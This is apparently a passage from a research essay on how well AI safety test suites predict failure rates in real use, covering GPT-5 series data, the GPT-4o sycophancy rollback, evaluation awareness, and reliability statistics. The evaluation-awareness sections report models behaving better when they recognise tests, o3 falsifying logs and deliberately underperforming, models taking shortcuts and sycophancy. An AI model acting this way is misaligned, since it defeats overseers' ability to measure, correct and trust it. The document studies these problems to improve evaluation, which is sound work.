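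For non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, the suite failure rate rose from 11.4% to 16.3% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the production rate fell from 31.0 to 23.6 per 100,000. A developer who trusted the suite would have held back an upgrade that reduced these failures in production by about a quarter. Both rates fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the suite rate dropped from 7.7% to zero while the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

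Some of the suite's wrong predictions come from differences too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI reports statistically significant improvements from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on only two topics, non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm, and production rates fell on both. A developer who ignored every smaller difference would have made two correct predictions but would have had no warning that hateful replies were about to double.

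### Scores that change between reports

The suite's scores for older models also change from one system card to the next. OpenAI reported a GPT-5.1 failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing of 16.3% in March 2026 and 1.0% in the GPT-5.5 card seven weeks later. In both cards, OpenAI notes that comparison values come from the latest versions of older models and that its evaluations vary somewhat. Whatever the cause, the reported rate for nominally the same model fell by about 15 percentage points, while no new release had changed the rate by more than 9.

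Such revisions can reverse a comparison. In the March scores, the rate of hateful replies rises from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4. The April card leaves GPT-5.4 at 5.7% but revises GPT-5.2 to 7.3%, so the rate falls instead. The comparison also reverses for sexual content involving minors, where GPT-5.2 is revised from 0.9% to 5.2% and GPT-5.4 stays at 3.4%. Production rates rose on both topics.

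With the April scores, the suite would have correctly predicted the direction of change in this upgrade on five of the nine topics instead of seven. It would have been wrong or tied on all four topics where the failure rate in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

Mistakes by the judge add to the problem. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the prompts on hate, which looked clearly worse than GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

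### Converting suite scores into a forecast

If the relationship between suite and production rates differs by topic, a developer could try to learn it from earlier models. That is the purpose of the straight lines, mentioned earlier, that Williams and colleagues fitted for each topic:

log(production rate) = α × log(suite failure rate) + β.

The slope α measures how strongly the production failure rate changes with the suite failure rate. If α is 1, the production rate is a fixed multiple of the suite rate, so halving one halves the other. If α is zero, the suite rate doesn't help predict the production rate. A negative α means that models which did worse on the suite did better in production.

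The slopes below come from refitting the lines to the published rates for the three earlier models. All other figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Topic | Slope α | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 from the suite | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
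| Hate | 0.16 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Violence | 0.40 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | none | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Only non-violent wrongdoing has a slope near 1, and two of the slopes are negative. The three earlier models had passed every extremism prompt, so their failure rates were all zero and there was no trend to fit. The researchers could forecast a rate of 0.1 only by adjusting the zeros slightly so that they could take logarithms, and the forecast was 46 times too low.

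Simulation had the smaller loss on six of the nine topics. Under the scoring rule described earlier, 24 of the 512 possible combinations of signs gave it an average advantage at least as large as the one observed, which gives the p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory.

About 97% of simulation's advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. On the other six topics the two methods were about equal, and no suite-based forecast was wrong by more than a factor of about 2.1. So a suite can give a tolerable forecast on some topics once a developer has production rates for earlier models.

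But most of the forecasts' accuracy came from the production rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer forecast than the suite on five of the nine topics, and the suite's forecast was only slightly closer on the other four. Adding the suite scores to what OpenAI already knew about production therefore made its forecasts worse overall.

More models would make the lines steadier if the suite stayed the same. OpenAI would have to keep the prompts, the judge and the model versions fixed for years, and the revised scores for GPT-5.1 suggest that this would be hard.

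### A failure that no suite was scoring

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

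OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the results on its test suites "generally looked good". None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because early users had liked it.

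OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so nobody can compare a suite score with a production rate here. The episode still shows why both claims should be limited to the behaviors a suite tests. Good scores on other behaviors put no upper limit on the rate of sycophancy, and better scores on them would not have meant that users encountered less of it.

Testing on real users did not help either. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and use of the product. The inputs were realistic, but nobody counted sycophantic replies. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for this update, and it acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. A model trained partly to earn good ratings was likely to do well on a test that relied partly on ratings.

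### A large and deliberate improvement

The claim that a difficult suite predicts which way the failure rate will move held up much better in October 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond more appropriately to people in distress. OpenAI published suite scores for the old and new versions, along with an estimate of how much the failure rate changed in production.

| Area | Suite failure rate, old version | Suite failure rate, new version | Fall on the suite | Estimated fall in production |
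|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Both rates fell in all three areas. OpenAI was trying to fix these failures, and the suite rates moved by 14 to 65 percentage points, far too much for sampling noise to reverse the direction. The rates for the nine topics in the GPT-5 series mostly changed by a few points, as a side effect of general retraining. Readers can reasonably trust the direction more after a large, deliberate repair, though companies are also more likely to publish figures on a repair that worked.

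The size of the improvement is less certain. In two of the three areas, the failure rate fell further on the suite than in production. OpenAI built these suites around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That favors the new version and may be one reason for the larger drop. OpenAI also used the same written descriptions of good and bad behavior to train the model and to measure it.

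False alarms could also explain the gap. OpenAI says it has to accept some in production to catch enough of the rare conversations that matter. Suppose 28 of every 100 failures it flagged before the update were false alarms, and their number stayed the same after it. If real failures fell by 90%, from 72 to about 7, the flagged total would fall from 100 to about 35, which matches the 65% drop OpenAI reported for severe symptoms.

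The self-harm figure also depends on the choice of suite. Failures fell by 61% on the suite in the table, but by 47% and 44% on two sets of self-harm prompts that the addendum scores separately. The estimated 65% fall in production reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI published only percentage reductions for production, not failure rates, so these figures can't be used to test the upper bound.

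### When the test is easier than real use

Both claims assume that the suite is harder than real use, but for medical advice it can be easier. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms at home and recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant had to choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

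When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, a failure rate of about 5%. Participants using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, a failure rate above 65%. A regulator who treated the 5% as an upper bound would have been wrong by a factor of about 13. Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

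Part of the gap comes from counting a different kind of failure, since a person can ignore a correct answer. But the models also did worse, mentioning a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. They failed about six times as often as when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later.

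The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ scored lowest when given the full scenario (90.8%) and highest in conversation (73.2%), although the differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

Two common substitutes for testing with people also predicted participants' performance poorly. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, to match the scenarios. Models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' scores, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their performance on each scenario had no relationship with real people's, and only a weak one when the task was deciding what to do next.

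The participants were paid to act out invented symptoms, and the models date from 2024, so the study doesn't measure how often a current chatbot fails with real patients. Newer models may ask better questions. But the study does reveal a kind of difficulty that hard prompts leave out, because people who write hard medical questions for test suites normally include everything needed to answer them.

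Deployment simulation would capture some of this difficulty because it replays users' real messages, including those that leave out details. But the judge in that method labels only the model's reply, not what the user does with it. If the reply lists three possible conditions and the user picks the wrong one, the method records no failure.

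## Whether models behave the same way in tests as in use

A test with exactly the right mix of prompts still gives the wrong failure rate if the model responds differently because it recognizes the test. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognize a test evaluation awareness. Let f_test(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x in a test, and f_use(x) the chance that it fails when a user sends the same input. Then:

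deployment failure rate − suite failure rate = Σ (p(x) − q(x)) f_test(x) + Σ p(x) (f_use(x) − f_test(x)).

Reweighting test results by usage shares can correct for differences in the mix of prompts, but not for differences in how the model behaves in tests and in use. Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities has the same weakness, because researchers measure those probabilities in tests. Replaying real conversations avoids the problem only if the model responds to a replay as it would to a user.

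In the worked example, the model fails on 5% of sensitive requests in use. Suppose it fails on only 1% of them in a test. Even with exact usage shares and an unlimited number of test items, reweighting would give about 11 failures per 100,000 uses instead of 15, because sensitive requests would contribute 1 failure instead of 5.

### How easily GPT-5.2 can tell

Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, replays of such conversations, and traditional tests. Some of the tests were alignment suites, which test for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). Others measured skill at coding, math and question answering.

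The study measured test awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full run and classified it as a test or as real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Another searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

| Measure | Alignment suites | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
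| Detector labels the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

On every skill test, the detector also labeled at least 98.9% of runs as tests. All three rates for the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

If GPT-5.2 behaved differently whenever it could recognize a test, results on these suites would be almost no guide to how it treats most users, because at most about 11 runs in a suite of 1,000 items would pass for real use. But the researchers asked the detector a direct question about a finished run, and a model in the middle of a task may never consider that question. The detector also relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and a model can recognize a math exam without answering it differently.

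GPT-5.2 was both the tested model and the detector. That is a sensible way to learn what GPT-5.2 itself can detect, but another model might detect signs in the replays that GPT-5.2 misses. The replays also continued GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas a real forecast would continue an older model's. In the little evidence available on real forecasts, GPT-5.4 stated that it was in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in its own real use.

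The traditional tests in this comparison did not include the Challenging Prompts suites, whose prompts come from real use and may be harder to recognize as tests. The near-perfect detection rates on the traditional tests therefore don't show that test awareness distorted the suite failure rates that earlier sections compared with production.

### Awareness that a model does not state

A model may be able to recognize a test without saying so, or may say so without changing its behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it separately. It cites 2025 work in which Needham and colleagues found that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance. That result doesn't show whether the models mention being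 tested or act differently because of it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared how well six open models recognize tests with how often their responses show it. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates test prompts from real WildChat messages. At each model's best layer, the pattern identified the test prompt in more than 70% of random pairs of one test prompt and one real message, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The pattern barely predicted which responses would contain such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19.

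Test prompts differ from users' messages in style as well as purpose, so the internal pattern that distinguishes them may partly reflect style. Even so, a model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the internal pattern grew steadily stronger with model size across 15 models.

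Anthropic's system cards also show stated awareness increasing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*. For Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate than for prior models. Sonnet 5 also did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but these two results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

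Different measures of whether models know they are being tested don't always agree on the trend. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic reported more stated awareness in that model than in other recent ones, while data from Anthropic's Petri tool suggested the opposite.

### Evidence that awareness changes behavior

Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness and rerunning the test. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, suppressing features that had grown stronger during alignment training. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing those related to fake or suspicious content made the model misbehave more and write much less often that it was being tested.

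The effect in Claude Opus 4.6 was narrower. Anthropic reports in the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concludes that the model may assist with misuse more often in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Another explanation it offers is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, the model would run the same check with real users, and suppressing awareness would remove a safeguard that also works in deployment.

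Anthropic found a similar pattern when it suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*. Cooperation with misuse rose, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. As far as this method can show, the improvement over those models did not come only from recognizing the tests. Suppression can also damage a model. One model returned empty responses when Heidari and colleagues altered its internal activity too strongly.

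Anthropic has since tried to measure how often evaluation awareness influences a decision. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that internal readings connect awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

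The misconduct rate without awareness depends heavily on whether awareness prevented misconduct or caused it. Suppose 2% of the audits had shown misconduct. The rate without awareness could be as high as 45% if awareness had prevented misconduct in every other transcript it influenced, or zero if it had caused all the misconduct. Neither extreme is likely, but the 43% figure alone can't rule out either.

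In a small outside experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an explicit statement that it was a test, and counted how often they took the shortcut.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no statement | Took the shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

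The newer model, Fable 5.2, took the shortcut 40% less often than the older one without the statement and 87% less often with it. A developer who compared the models only on an openly labeled benchmark would greatly overestimate the improvement, because the label had a much larger effect on Fable 5.2 than on the older model. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and this comparison used only one artificial task. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on a separate coding benchmark with exploitable flaws.

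### When awareness makes a model look worse

Awareness of being tested doesn't always lower a model's failure rate. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A developer who used the test results to predict the failure rate in real use would have overestimated it.

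The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain part of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they took the aim to be resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, probably because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. This correlation doesn't prove that the guess caused the failure, since the warnings may have looked more suspicious in some scenarios than in others. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they matched test scenarios to real cases only approximately.

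The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real Codex cases. The Codex rates are hundreds of times the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT. The researchers chose the Codex cases to resemble the test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to assume that test awareness is as rare in coding work as in ordinary chat.

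Earlier work from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also found no simple relationship between models' awareness of being tested and their misconduct. During o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI says in its 2026 post on metagaming that these statements affected how often the released o3 misbehaved. But in several tests, misconduct stayed about as common during training even as metagaming increased.

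Later training lowered o3's rates of metagaming and misconduct on one test and raised them on another. On a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning about oversight in the log test or only stopped stating that reasoning.

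Other research is just as divided. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that stated awareness of being tested inflates open models' safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had only a limited effect, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that compliance rates differed by more than 1% between apparent settings in only five of 25 models. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed between models, and note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request that appears to have no real consequences.

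A developer therefore can't correct a test suite's failure rate by assuming that every model fails more often in use than in tests. The developer would have to take measurements on the specific model and kind of failure to know whether to raise or lower the rate, and by how much.

### Failures that awareness may not affect

Many failures should be about as common in tests as in use. In both settings, a model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will give that date, and an agent that misreads a file path can delete the wrong folder. Recognizing a test would help with such errors only if it made the model check its work more carefully. It is more likely to matter when the model could have behaved well but didn't, as when it assists with misuse or takes a forbidden shortcut.

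The categories developers track can mix these kinds of failure. An ordinary factual error may not depend on the model's awareness of being tested. But Williams and colleagues count a false claim as a fabricated fact only when the model's own reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue, and a model might avoid such claims when it thinks its honesty is being tested.

For chatbots, the mix of prompts can cause much larger errors than any effect of awareness measured so far. GPT-5.4's failure rate on sexual content was 61 times as high on the Challenging Prompts as in production. The benchmark statement cut Fable 5.2's failure rate to roughly a fifth. If recognizing the Challenging Prompts as a test had the same effect on a model similar to GPT-5.4, its failure rate on the suite would still be about 12 times its rate in use, and so would still be an upper bound.

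Test awareness is a more serious problem for the scheming and reward-hacking suites, where GPT-5.2 most often stated that it was being tested. A model can change the behavior these suites measure when it recognizes a test, so a failure rate near zero could mean that it behaves well in general or only in tests.

Coding agents can still recognize a test when it replays real conversations. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal the simulation and that newer models notice these inconsistencies more easily. A simulation that was realistic enough for one model may not be for its successor, so OpenAI would have to measure test awareness again with each release.

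## What has to be assumed before a suite result supports a probability

Suppose a model behaves the same in tests as in use and fails 20 of 500 suite items. To turn that count into a probability that the next user will encounter a failure, the developer needs a reason to connect those items with untested uses. Statisticians recognize three such reasons: the developer drew the items at random from use, has grounds to think they resemble future uses in every way that affects failure, or starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the results.

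### Random selection from use

In survey sampling, the probability comes from the way the researcher draws the sample. Suppose a product has N uses in a month, and each use i has a known chance πᵢ, above zero, of entering the sample. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model fails on use i and 0 otherwise. Over repeated draws, the average of

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the sampled uses, equals the true failure rate. The developer doesn't have to assume anything about the model or its users, because the only randomness in the calculation is the draw itself. Random selection is also what makes the correlation in Meng's identity zero on average.

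A curated suite can't meet these conditions. A use that no author thought of has no chance of selection, and an invented prompt that no user ever sends isn't part of the population. At most, random selection supports a statement about the list of prompts it draws from. If a developer writes 50,000 prompts and tests a random 500, the confidence interval describes the 50,000.

Even a random sample of real traffic represents only the period it comes from. Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates, so they also had to assume that users would keep making similar requests.

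### Items that resemble future uses

If the suite's items were not drawn at random from real use, a developer can instead argue that outcomes on the suite and in future use are exchangeable. Outcomes are exchangeable if the probability of any pattern of passes and failures depends only on how many failures it contains. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence behaves like a series of independent draws with a single unknown failure rate. If suite items and future uses belonged to one such sequence, the suite failure rate would estimate the rate in use, and the usual confidence interval would apply.

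Hardly anyone would believe this of a red-team suite and ordinary chat. A weaker assumption is that items and uses are exchangeable once they share certain features z, such as topic, length and how hard the user presses:

P(failure | z, suite item) = P(failure | z, real use).

The developer can then weight the results for each z by its share of use, as in the reweighting view. The features have to include everything that affects failure and differs in frequency between the suite and use. Topic alone is probably not enough, given how much the relationship between suite and production rates for hate changed from one GPT-5-series model to the next.

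Many published intervals depend on exchangeability. NIST's generalized accuracy, for example, treats a benchmark's items as exchangeable with others the same source might have produced. Jones and colleagues make a similar assumption about test and deployment prompts, and they limit their misuse forecasts to "non-adaptive adversaries", who don't change their prompts in response to the model. For a curated suite, exchangeability supports a probability about further prompts from the same writers or generator. To apply that probability to real use, the developer has to show that users' requests are like those prompts.

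### Degrees of belief

A Bayesian assessor describes their initial beliefs about the failure rate with a prior distribution and updates it on the test results. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that the resulting confidence has a "radically different" meaning from the classical kind. Suppose that a model passes every test, and an assessor claims 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. In the classical sense, this means that a model with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all, which is a probability about the test results rather than the failure rate. In the Bayesian sense, it means that the assessor thinks there is a 95% probability that the rate is below one in 1,000.

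An assessor can get such a probability from any suite, even a curated one, by stating a belief about how the suite failure rate relates to the rate in use. On the seven topics where GPT-5.4 failed any suite items, its suite failure rate was between 61 and about 1,230 times its production rate. A developer who expected the same range of ratios for other models would convert a suite failure rate of 3.9% into 3 to 64 failures per 100,000 uses. GPT-5.2 had that suite rate for sexual content, but its measured production rate was 88.7 per 100,000, above even this wide range. Testing more suite items would hardly narrow the range, because its width comes from uncertainty about the ratio between suite and production rates.

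### A bound that assumes nothing about untested use

A developer who makes no assumptions about untested uses can still apply the coverage bound from the reweighting view. If the suite validly represents a share c of use, and the failure rate within that share is r, the deployment failure rate is at most c·r + (1 − c), which allows for a failure on every use the suite leaves out. If c is 99% and r is zero, the deployment failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. That is about three times the highest rate that Williams and colleagues measured for any kind of failure in GPT-5.4.

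Engineers use the same reasoning for hardware. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a designer who assumes that components can fail only in certain ways. The designer estimates the probability that this assumption holds, called assumption coverage, and gets a cautious figure for the system by supposing that it fails whenever the assumption is false.

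The developer also has to allow for uncertainty about r. By the rule of three, passing 1,000 representative items puts an upper limit of 0.3% on r, so with c at 99%, the upper limit on the deployment failure rate is about 1.3%. This limit still holds if the suite's items are harder than the real uses they stand for.

Reducing the bound takes a lot of evidence about usage. To claim at most 10 failures per 100,000, the developer needs c to be at least 99.99%, even if r is zero. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to draw about 30,000 uses at random and find that every one is of a kind the suite represents. But if the developer ran the model on those 30,000 uses and it passed them all, that would support the same limit without the suite. The advantage of the coverage check is that it concerns what users ask for, so the developer can reuse it for the next model as long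 as usage stays the same.

### How low a failure rate testing can establish

Even tests under real operating conditions can't establish that aircraft software meets the failure rates regulators want. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one such system would wait about 10 billion hours, on average, to see a single failure.

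| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a useful test would take even longer.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the drop in failure rate as they repair bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates reaches the required level after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* likewise concludes that testing can put a limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics.

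Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence, such as a good development process or a record of successful earlier versions, could make up for what tests can't show. They found that adding it to test results supports somewhat stronger claims, but not nearly strong enough, because there is too little evidence overall and better statistics can't fix that. A record of steady improvement is less reassuring than it seems, because in some large programs a further repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it, just as reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to another.

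For chatbots, the waiting time is a smaller obstacle because developers can run many copies at once. By the rule of three, a claim of fewer than one failure per billion replies needs about three billion replies without a failure, or a little over a day of ChatGPT's reported traffic. Judging the replies is harder. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether engineers can trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. For a chatbot, the oracle is whatever judges its replies, and it could pass all three billion if it can't recognize some kind of failure.

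Many of the failures that OpenAI counts in ChatGPT are common enough to avoid these limits. A developer can test for a rate of 10 per 100,000 with tens of thousands of randomly drawn replies. The limits matter for catastrophic failures, where even one in a billion may be too many. How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence they want. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

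### Conservative Bayesian inference

When tests produce few failures or none, a Bayesian conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a complete prior usually includes details that nobody can justify. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the result is the least favorable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

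Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had a rate p of about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher. Suppose the manufacturer aimed for a rate ε, a hundred times lower than p, and the assessor has a prior confidence θ of 90% that it succeeded.

The least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

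θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n gives about 69 million miles.

| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% confident that the car meets its goal | 69 million |
| Classical test, no prior | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% confident that the car meets its goal | 476 million |

A chatbot developer might already be 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 per 100,000. By the same formula, the developer would need about 755 randomly drawn uses without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 100 per 100,000. Under the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000.

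The prior reduces the amount of testing needed. In both examples, the assessor starts with 90% confidence, and the tests add only five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a stop. A chatbot developer would need comparably good grounds for such a prior. Zhao and colleagues also show that no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim of a fatality rate below the manufacturer's goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

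One failure can greatly increase the testing needed. To claim a rate below 4.12 per billion miles after one fatality, the conservative method needs 3.88 billion miles in total, compared with 243 million for a classical test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find that conservative assumptions also greatly increase the testing needed when there are no failures. To be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor whose prior treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who specifies only three ranges of that prior, and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861.

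### From a test environment to real use

These calculations require tests drawn from the conditions of use, so they can't be applied directly to a curated suite. Zhao and colleagues also study a car that has passed its tests in one city and is about to move to another. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. After 69 million fatality-free miles in the old city, the further miles needed in the new one are:

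| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more miles in the new city than in the old one. The assessor had a strong prior for the old city, but has only a belief about how the new one compares.

If we let the old city stand for a difficult suite and the new one for real use, φ becomes the developer's confidence that the model fails no more often in use than on the suite. Suppose the model passes every suite item and the developer tests no real uses. The formula in the paper then implies that confidence about the rate in use can never exceed

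1 − (1 − φ)/θ,

however many items the suite has. With θ at 90%, a developer who is 90% sure that the suite is at least as hard as real use can reach at most about 89% confidence. To reach 95%, φ must be above 95.5%. A larger suite can't raise this limit, but evidence comparing the suite with real use can.

The basic version of the method also treats outcomes as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that this can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If successes tend to come in streaks, software with an unacceptable failure rate can still pass a very long test. Salako and Zhao show how to include doubts about independence in the calculation. But once those doubts are included, further successes can lower the conservative confidence when the prior evidence is weak, according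 to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

Missing detail can also make a seemingly cautious assessment too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or miss a real danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor who tries to use the data conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot suite that counts needless refusals and harmful answers together discards the same kind of detail.

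Bishop and colleagues suggest collecting the missing evidence in stages, a method they call confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, a manufacturer limits a vehicle's early use, and each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about the next. An AI developer could expand access to a model in the same way if it can recognize failures when they occur.

### Attackers who adapt

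All of this assumes that the mix of uses is stable, and attackers can change it deliberately. Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's uses are attacks and that 1% of those succeed, so attacks cause 1 failure per 100,000 uses. Then someone posts a prompt that works half the time, and the other attackers copy it. The model's chance of failing on any given prompt hasn't changed, but attacks now cause 50 failures per 100,000 uses.

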